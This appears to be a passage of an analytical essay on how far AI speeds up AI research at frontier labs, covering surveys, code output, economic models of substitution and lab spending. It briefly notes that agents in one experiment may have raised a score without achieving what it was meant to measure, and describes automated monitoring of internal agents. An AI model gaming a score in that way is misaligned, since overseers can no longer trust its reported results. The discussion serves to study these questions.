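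It is unclear what "four times the output" means here. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one literal reading, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work for each hour they do now, with no loss of quality and no burnout. Redwood argues that a gain of that size would be reason to expect much faster AI progress, and doubts how far Anthropic endorses the number.

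Part of the difference between Anthropic's 4 and METR's 2 may be real, because Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model, more practice and colleagues who build the tools. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from such surveys that the magnitudes are hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. The trend is less clear if it rests on comparing these two surveys, which had different questions and respondents. A randomized trial of what a more capable model adds, which Cunningham and colleagues ask for, would be far more informative. METR's experience suggests that such a trial would have to pay participants well.

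### Counting code

AI companies also have objective records of coding output. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

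The share of code written by Claude is weak evidence of uplift. An engineer who dictates to Claude exactly what she would have typed has handed over 100% of the code and may have gained nothing. The two figures also don't fit together perfectly. If output rose eightfold and up to a fifth of it didn't come from Claude, engineers could be merging as much as 1.6 times their earlier total without Claude's help, yet some of them report not having written a line by hand in months. Anthropic explains at least part of this discrepancy by noting that its attribution has gaps and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software.

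Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, examines what could inflate the eightfold rise. AI may write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. Kwa doubts that this explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times. A more serious possibility is that some of the added code is code nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check.

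In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the company gained the value of the fixes, which could be large or small, rather than four years of an engineer's time.

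Two other studies used AI models to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) applied this method to 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. These figures cover only work that people chose to do with Claude Code. They seem inconsistent with the low gains in value that METR's staff reported in the survey a few weeks later, most likely because saving time on selected tasks doesn't produce an equal gain in useful work.

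Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, whose code is public. Three AI models estimated how many hours each of 7,524 changes would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI used the median estimate for each change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier and about 1% in the second half of 2025. On three quarters of the days, even these engineers, who build a leading coding tool, produced less than 12 hours' worth. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also imprecise, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the median change.

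### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week coding and 60% on everything else, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 64% of a week (60% plus 4%), so the researcher can do about 1.6 times as much. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only 1.67 times as much, because everything else would still take 60% of a week. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

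The calculation assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If more code can partly make up for less of the rest, the researcher gains more by changing how the week is spent. Kwa gives the formula for someone who divides time as well as possible:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

U is the uplift, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is the speedup in coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. At σ = 1, the formula becomes g^β. With β = 0.4 and g = 10, the formula gives the following results.

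| σ between coding and other work | Time spent coding, with AI | Code written, relative to before | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 40% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 87% | 22 | 4.6 |

The tenfold speedup is the same in every row. At σ = 0.5, most of the time saved on coding goes to the other work, which is now scarce relative to code. At σ = 2, the researcher spends nearly all their time coding, because coding is now so fast that it is worth using code on problems they used to solve by thinking.

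Even if σ is known, the question of how much AI helps a researcher has several correct answers. METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. In the row for σ = 1, AI lets the researcher finish the old week's work 1.6 times as fast. The new week's work, which includes ten times as much code, would have taken 4.6 weeks without AI and is worth 2.5 times as much as the old week's. METR shows that the gain in value always lies between the two time savings if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly.

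This explains some of the variation in the estimates. The randomized trials come closest to measuring the saving on old tasks, although participants had begun choosing different tasks by the follow-up. The transcripts and the Codex data measure the saving on new tasks, which is why they produce the largest estimates. Anthropic's poll asked about projects that people would have had anyway, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may still answer about their new tasks.

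Coding includes many kinds of tasks, and a tenfold speedup on the ones people give to an AI system may not apply to the rest. METR makes this criticism of an Anthropic study of the whole economy, which used conversations with Claude to infer a productivity gain of about 17%. The study assumed that the time saved on the queries people sent would apply to every task in the same occupational category. If people mostly send Claude the translations or memos it does fastest, the true gain could be much smaller.

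The same goes for longer time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR (2026), discussing its own measurements, points out that a model can't take over every task shorter than its 50% time horizon. Some tasks are worth delegating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. And a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix. Converting a time horizon into an uplift would require records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and correcting.

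Kwa works backward from the increase in code output to the uplift. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and code output rose eightfold, the uplift at σ = 1 is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. At a low σ, researchers shift time away from coding, so producing eight times the code requires an enormous coding speedup, which frees a lot of time for other work. At a high σ, they spend most of their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough. These two effects almost exactly cancel when the increase in output is near e² (about 7.4), as it is here.

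The estimate is more sensitive to its inputs. Kwa set coding's share of time at one half after asking around informally. A share of one third would give an uplift of exactly 2 at σ = 1. Allowing for AI's smaller effect on difficult code lowers Kwa's range to between 2.3 and 2.7, and allowing for wordiness as well lowers it to about 2. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for Anthropic and notes that others at METR disagree.

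Research also depends on computing power, so the pace of AI progress rises by less than researchers' output does. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is proportional to researchers' effective labour to the power 0.55 and to computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, the tenfold coding speedup that became an uplift of 1.6 speeds up progress only 1.3-fold. Kwa's figure of 2.8 would speed up progress 1.8-fold, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would speed it up 2.1-fold.

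That last number conflicts with Anthropic's own assessment. In the Mythos Preview system card, as Kwa quotes it, the company put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and said most of it came from engineering rather than research judgement. If Greenblatt's exponents are roughly right, doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5, so an uplift between 2 and 3 would fit the assessment, but a true uplift of 4 would not. In July 2026, Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers and was below its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was still well below the level of those staff.

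These assessments address the most important question, the speed of AI research as a whole, and Anthropic has far better data on it than anyone outside the company. But Anthropic is assessing itself and hasn't published how it measures its pace. Crossing the threshold would also affect its safety obligations. The assessments therefore deserve more weight than a poll of employees but less than a measurement that others could check.

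### What uplift can and can't show about complementarity

An uplift of 2 or 3 is a rough measure of how much output a laboratory would lose if its researchers stopped using AI. It does not show whether AI makes researchers more valuable, which depends on whether a researcher's marginal product grows as AI improves.

Uplift, or output per researcher, can rise while a researcher's marginal product falls. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 researchers and AI labour equal to 900 more, uplift keeps rising until AI can do 90% of the tasks. By then, a researcher's marginal product has peaked and fallen back to where it started, but a series of uplift estimates would not show the fall. Uplift studies also leave out the work AI does without people, which is where substitution would appear first.

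The data on coding are evidence of how easily coding can substitute for other research work, which σ measures. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time before AI, the other work would keep any speedup from more than doubling the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much. Kwa calculates that if σ were 0.3, an eightfold increase would require a 114-fold speedup in coding and would leave people spending only 3.5% of their time on it. If σ were 0.5, it would require a 23-fold speedup, with 17% of their time spent on coding. Kwa considers even the figures for 0.5 extreme and concludes that σ is at least that high.

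This is a rare estimate of the elasticity between tasks that comes from AI research itself. The models in the previous section borrowed theirs from studies of capital and labour. But the estimate is fragile. If wordiness accounts for nearly half of the increase, real output rose only 4.4-fold, and the same reasoning with coding at 17% of people's time allows a σ as low as about 0.4. If engineers write code because it has become fun, as Kwa suspects some do, the bound is weaker still. Even a σ of 0.5 or 0.7 is below 1, which means the tasks are complements.

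Anthropic's account of its own bottlenecks supports the same conclusion. Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, so human review limits how much the company can use. Its staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. One would expect both if AI had made the output of some tasks abundant while the people needed for other tasks remained scarce. But the review bottleneck may not last, since Claude also reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

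Records of how researchers spend their time would show better than another estimate of uplift whether coding and the rest of research are complements or substitutes. If coding has become much faster, they are complements if it now takes a smaller share of researchers' week and substitutes if it takes a larger one. Kwa points out that Anthropic could measure this directly.

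## What AI can do in AI research without people

Whether AI can replace researchers depends on what it can achieve alone, whereas uplift measures what it achieves with people. By Cunningham and colleagues' demanding standard, AI research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. A laboratory whose AI met this standard could still employ people, perhaps because a regulator required it. A laboratory could also delegate most of its daily work to AI long before its AI met the standard, and the evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that the leading companies were doing so.

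### How much research the companies delegate

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It introduces a prototype R&D Automation Index, which divides the company's AI research and development into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time and gives each a level on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, AI has no part in the task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

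Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. In nearly two thirds of the research in August, Claude did a lot of the work but a person directed it closely (AL3). More than 90% of the research that month was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

These numbers don't convert neatly into the task model's automated share α, which counts only what AI can do without people. Counting only the work at AL4 as automated gives an α of 0.26, and at σ = 0.5 the same researchers could then never do more than 1.8 times what they did without AI. This leaves out the help people get with tasks they direct closely. Counting AL3 as well raises the ceiling to at least 100 times, but ignores the time people spend directing that work. Kwa's estimate of uplift at Anthropic, about 2.5, is already above the lower ceiling, so if σ is near 0.5, a good part of the gain must come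 from tasks that Claude doesn't lead.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A written record may show that an engineer gave Claude a task and later merged the result, but not how long she spent thinking about it in between. Weighting tasks by staff time is also a problem, because people spend less time on a task once Claude takes it over. If the weights were kept up to date, the task would count for less just as it became automated, while an index with old weights would miss whatever people had started doing instead.

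thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of the index by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. The second step needs more than a continuation of the trend. If Claude led every task, people would still be supervising every task.

The time that supervision takes therefore matters, and some of it is already automated. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work with tools) were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Mint reports that an online monitor checks all their actions before they take effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour, so somebody still has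 to judge whether the research is good.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that, by the company's own measurements, it has built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so unless failures were rare, agents finished well under half of all the tasks they attempted at that length without help.

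Until November 2026, nearly all such figures came from the companies themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside assessment with extensive access, including about 15 interviews with staff and scores for unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people and less from AI working fully autonomously, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is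 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

If METR is right, research at Anthropic has sped up a great deal while people and AI still mostly work together, so a faster pace alone would be poor evidence that AI has begun to replace researchers. Outsiders can't check this properly because the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers go faster.

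Anthropic placed its July 2026 models below its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Why agents find improvements quickly and then stall

Agents sometimes improve AI systems with very little help. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the code that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 that Karpathy had not found himself, which cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by roughly 11%. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code that trains the company's Gemini models by 23%.

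It is tempting to multiply such results by the number of agents a company could run. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why that could be a serious mistake. Both work at METR. In their model, the possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them if they search for long enough. An agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but can reach only a fraction λ of the apples (this λ has nothing to do with the exponent for duplicated effort). If x_H is the money spent on people, x_A the money spent on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples, then

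apples remaining = λ e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ) e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The second represents the high apples, which only people can reach, so it doesn't include money spent on agents.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents can reach half the apples and, for the same money, find them ten times as fast as people. Let one unit of spending pay for one researcher for a week, and let r_H be 0.1, so a researcher finds just under a tenth of the remaining apples each week.

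| Spending, in researcher-weeks | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 32% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% |
| 5 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 86% | 50% |

With one week's budget, agents find more than three times as much as people. The second week's budget adds only 12 percentage points to the agents' total, and after the fifth week they find almost nothing more. People catch up at 6.9 weeks and keep finding more. A company that compared the two after one week would therefore conclude that agents were far better researchers, but it would conclude the opposite if it waited ten weeks.

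In July 2026 METR proposed a measure along these lines, the expenditure horizon, which compares what agents and people achieve for the same money. A time horizon instead measures whether a model can finish a task of a given length. In the apple-picking model, the point where people catch up depends almost entirely on the agents' reach, meaning the share of apples they can pick. Halving the price of agents hardly moves that point, because they run out of apples within reach either way. Raising their reach from half the apples to three quarters doubles it to 13.9 weeks, and raising it to seven eighths adds another 6.9 weeks. A count of researcher-equivalents would not distinguish the effect of cheaper agents from the effect of more capable ones.

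The best plan in the example is to spend the budget on agents for the first 2.2 weeks and on people after that. At the switch, agents have found 44% of the apples, and an extra dollar yields as many apples whether it is spent on a person or an agent. When a model with a longer reach comes out, the company should switch back to agents for a while. Progress then comes in jumps, although Cunningham and Shetty expect it to look smooth in practice because companies release models so often.

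Suppose people have worked on an algorithm for years and left only a few improvements to find, half of them easy. An agent can still find the easy half and beat the best human result, since people in this model miss easy improvements as often as hard ones. In the example, this gain is worth 6.9 weeks of human work, however long people have already worked on the algorithm. Running the same agent again gains nothing, whereas a second team of people would make as much proportional progress as the first.

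Automating the first tasks in the task model makes each person more productive. Here, by contrast, people find only 56% as many apples in a week of work after the agents' first pass as they would have otherwise, because fewer are left. They still find the same share of the remaining apples as before, so agents have neither sped them up nor made them unnecessary.

Cunningham and Shetty leave out that a human discovery can create new low apples, which would make people and agents more complementary. For instance, a new way of training a network comes with settings that an agent can tune.

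The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, is a useful test because it records every improvement. In 77 records since May 2024, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Cunningham and Shetty counted four recent improvements whose contributors said that AI had helped. Of the two they describe, one saved about 1.2% of the training time by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and the other saved about 0.9% by combining two operations on the chip. The average record saved more than 4%. One of the largest human contributions was Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a network during training). It saved 21% and is now used to train models with up to a trillion parameters.

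The comparison is a little unfair to AI, which started after the easiest gains were gone. It is also dated, because Cunningham and Shetty wrote in April 2026 and some of the benchmarks they cite for agents making only "surface-level" improvements are from 2025. Their estimate of how far agents could improve a well-optimised algorithm in March 2026 is imprecise too, at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

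In this model, agents can also keep making progress if the improvements they find make the next generation more capable. This requires enough improvements just beyond the current generation's reach, and nobody knows how many there are. Agents could produce an impressive burst of discoveries on their own whether few or many such improvements remain.

### Agents and researchers on the same problem

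Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

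AI is clearly better than people at making code run faster, but it is harder to say by how much. Anthropic points out that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that nobody has optimised has many easy improvements left.

In a broader comparison, also from April 2026, human researchers and AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

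This is stronger evidence of substitution than the optimisation test. It fits the apple-picking model badly, because at 97% there is hardly any room for slower people to overtake the agents later. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents may have raised the score without achieving everything it was meant to measure. The comparison group was also only two researchers, who had far fewer hours than the agents.

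Agents do worse when nobody supplies a score. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome, so the problem wasn't limited to Claude. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail. The judges knew the questions better than anyone, but they may have preferred their own way of answering them.

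Agents could do the engineering in both experiments, but only one gave them a numerical score for checking whether an idea had worked. In the other, they had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer. This difference may explain why the experiment with the score went better.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how well Claude models judge what to do next in research. It collected 129 moments from real working sessions, between January and March 2026, in which a researcher investigating an open-ended problem took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025,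 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

The 64% comes from moments Anthropic picked because the researcher had chosen badly, and Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Taking both figures at face value, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if more than about 68% of researchers' decisions were weak, which seems unlikely for good researchers. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either figure alone, although it also relies on one Claude model judging others.

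The two results also suggest that researchers would do better at both kinds of moment if they asked Claude for a second opinion and could tell whether its suggestion was better than their own. But telling which is better also takes judgement, and the test doesn't measure whether researchers have it.

### The work that still needs people

According to Anthropic, its new engineers carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude does the first kind of work very well and is improving fast at the second. A Claude judge found that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended engineering tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about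 two hours to find the single debugging flag responsible, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

The third kind of work needs research taste. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say a shortage of people could hold back algorithmic progress, and one reason is that AI agents lack taste.

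Anthropic doubts that this shortage will hold AI back for long. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and the company says that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only had to set direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, each of them could steer far more research. AI might also acquire taste in time, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked.

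The last point is reasonable speculation. The NanoGPT records partly support the first, because many of the gains came from importing known techniques or upgrading software. But Muon, which came from original research, saved about as much time as five average records combined. If a few choices account for a large part of the progress, counting ideas or hours understates the importance of taste.

Judging results becomes more important as agents run more experiments. Some of the changes that helped in Karpathy's experiment were just new random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine a network's starting point. A lucky seed can improve a score without improving the method. An agent that tries 700 changes will find some that look good by chance, and someone has to work out which ones will still help in a larger model.

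In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that workers who knew more about their field got more high-quality work out of the agent. It concluded that coding agents weren't substituting for expertise. The study covers users in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI researchers, who may be better than most people at using an agent in areas they don't know well.

AI has most trouble replacing people where checking an answer takes a lot of time or money. Testing whether a piece of code runs faster takes seconds, but a new architecture may work well in a small model and fail in a large one, and finding out takes a long and expensive training run. Cunningham and Shetty therefore suggest that easy improvements are scarce in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and more plentiful in elicitation, getting more out of a finished model through better prompts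 and tools. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help most with work that can be verified quickly and at little expense.

How far this uneven progress can go depends on how the parts of an AI system fit together. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which a system needs two algorithms and their computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A is the efficiency of the whole, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its two parts. As with Amdahl's law, if the parts initially use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, the whole can become at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

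AI could be superhuman at the half of AI research that is easier to verify and still speed up progress only temporarily. The speedup would last longer if AI learned to judge architectures from small experiments that use little compute, because the other half would then be easier to verify too.

### An experiment with agents alone, people alone and both

The comparisons so far differ in their problems, budgets and judges. A better experiment would give the same project and budget to agents alone, to people alone and to people working with agents. Its results would need careful interpretation, as shown by the laboratory in the earlier example, which has one unit of researchers, nine units of AI labour and a σ of 0.5.

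| Share of tasks AI can do | People alone | Agents alone | Both | Added by one more unit of researchers, at the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Agents alone produce nothing in the first two rows, because research in this model needs every task and agents can't do all of them. But one more researcher is worth three times as much in the first row as in the second, where there are already enough people for the tasks AI can't do. Removing everyone shows whether AI can do the whole job, but the experiment would also have to vary the size of the human team to show whether AI substitutes for the next researcher.

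Nor would it settle whether AI complements researchers if a mixed team beat both an all-human team and an all-AI team. In the apple-picking example, a team with ten weeks' money finds 63% of the apples if it spends it all on people, 50% if it spends it all on agents and 75% with the best mixture. The mixture does best because agents are cheaper for the low apples and people can reach the high ones, not because agents make people more productive. Researchers and AI would be complements in the sense that matters for hiring if adding a person to a project achieved more with agents than without them.

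The budget would have to include computing power for experiments, since agents can use a lot of it testing mediocre ideas. The project should start from code that earlier agents have already improved, and run long enough for the agents to stall if they are going to. Experts should judge the results without knowing which team produced them. The winning methods should then be tested in a much larger model. Without that step, the agents in the weak-supervision experiment would have looked like complete replacements for the two researchers.

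Such a trial would be expensive, and several teams would have to attempt each project to rule out chance. Companies could publish some useful information sooner, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces, which Cunningham and colleagues ask for. That share is more relevant than the share of work that Claude leads, because a single good idea may contribute more to the next model than a hundred hours of delegated work.

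In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing data consists mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research companies have automated. Benchmarks also can't show whether automation speeds up progress in AI capabilities more than safety research, or whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that the public depends almost entirely on information that companies choose to release.

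One measure Chan and colleagues propose is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computer chips, instead of to people. It doesn't require anyone to judge how autonomous an agent was. A company that can replace researchers with AI at lower cost has a strong reason to shift spending from people to capital, regardless of the answers its staff or its models give about who is leading the work.

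## What hiring, pay and spending reveal about the value of researchers

AI companies' spending on people and computing power is evidence of how much people still add to research. Budgets have an advantage over surveys because managers waste a lot of money if they choose the wrong mix of people and machines, but lose nothing by answering a questionnaire carelessly.

### Why a share of spending measures a contribution

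Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics. If a company does its research at the lowest possible cost, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. This elasticity is the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input.

If a laboratory's last dollar spent on researchers adds more research than its last dollar spent on compute, it can get more research for the same money by shifting spending to researchers. It would keep doing so until an extra dollar added the same amount of research either way. Suppose the laboratory then spends $30 million a year on researchers and $70 million on compute. With constant returns to scale, 1% more of both costs $1 million and adds 1% to research. Hiring 1% more researchers costs $0.3 million, so it adds 0.3%. The elasticity of research with respect to researchers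 is therefore 0.3, which equals their share of spending.

In symbols, write w for the cost of a researcher, and p_K and p_E for the prices of AI labour and experiment compute. At the lowest cost,

F_L / w = F_K / p_K = F_E / p_E,

so every price is proportional to a marginal product. The researchers' share of spending, wL / (wL + p_K·K + p_E·E), then equals

F_L·L / (F_L·L + F_K·K + F_E·E) = F_L·L / R,

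because under constant returns the marginal products times the quantities add up to the whole of R. The right-hand side is the elasticity: 1% more researchers means 0.01L more people, and each of them adds F_L.

If a researcher costs $4,000 a day, an agent costs $200 and a company keeps buying both, it must expect an extra day of the researcher's work to add 20 times as much as an extra day of the agent's. A rise in researchers' pay alone reveals much less about their value relative to agents, because a company whose research has become more profitable will pay more for every scarce input.

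All this assumes that companies choose well. If they don't, the shares still show what managers believe about marginal products, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. If a company has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more researcher, that researcher costs more than her own salary, so the pay bill understates what people add. A compute bill can also understate what chips add. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic has consistently had more customer demand than compute. If so, an extra chip would have been worth more to the company than it cost.

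### Who the companies are hiring

Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the total staff of frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post, puts the growth at 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic, twofold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, comparisons with DeepMind are rough because many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind.

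Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its headcount grew about 2.7-fold a year, at the upper end of Epoch AI's earlier range. During that period, Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26%.

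But most of these companies' job openings are not for researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open positions in early March. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, compared with 17% and 18% a year earlier. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. One posting can lead to ten hires or none, so these shares are only a rough guide to who joined.

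Even so, growth in total headcount could greatly overstate growth in the number of researchers. Suppose a third of Anthropic's 940 employees were researchers at the end of 2024, as were 12% of the staff it added afterwards. The number of researchers would then have grown about 1.75-fold a year while total headcount grew 2.7-fold. The one-third figure is a guess. To avoid such guesses, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately.

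### Hiring inside a growing budget

A laboratory could end up with 2.5 times as many researchers as before either because AI made researchers more valuable, or because its budget grew even faster while AI took over part of the researchers' share of it. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | Before | Later, researchers dearer | Later, AI takes a larger share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research budget | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million |
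| Researchers | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Cost of each researcher | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Researchers' share of the budget | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Headcount grows by the same factor in both cases. Only the cost of each researcher and their share of the budget differ.

Anthropic's budget did grow about that fast. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and that its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Personnel costs rose even faster than compute, by 486% to $3.15 billion, which implies about $0.54 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates how much of the compute went to training, research and internal use. The shares in the last two rows below are calculated from these amounts.

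| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personnel | $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion |
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Personnel as a share of personnel and all compute | 19% | 26% |
| Researchers' share of research spending, if every employee were a researcher | 31% | 35% |

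On these figures, Anthropic spent a growing share of its money on people while Claude took over more of the work. That suggests Claude complements people, but there are two reasons to doubt it.

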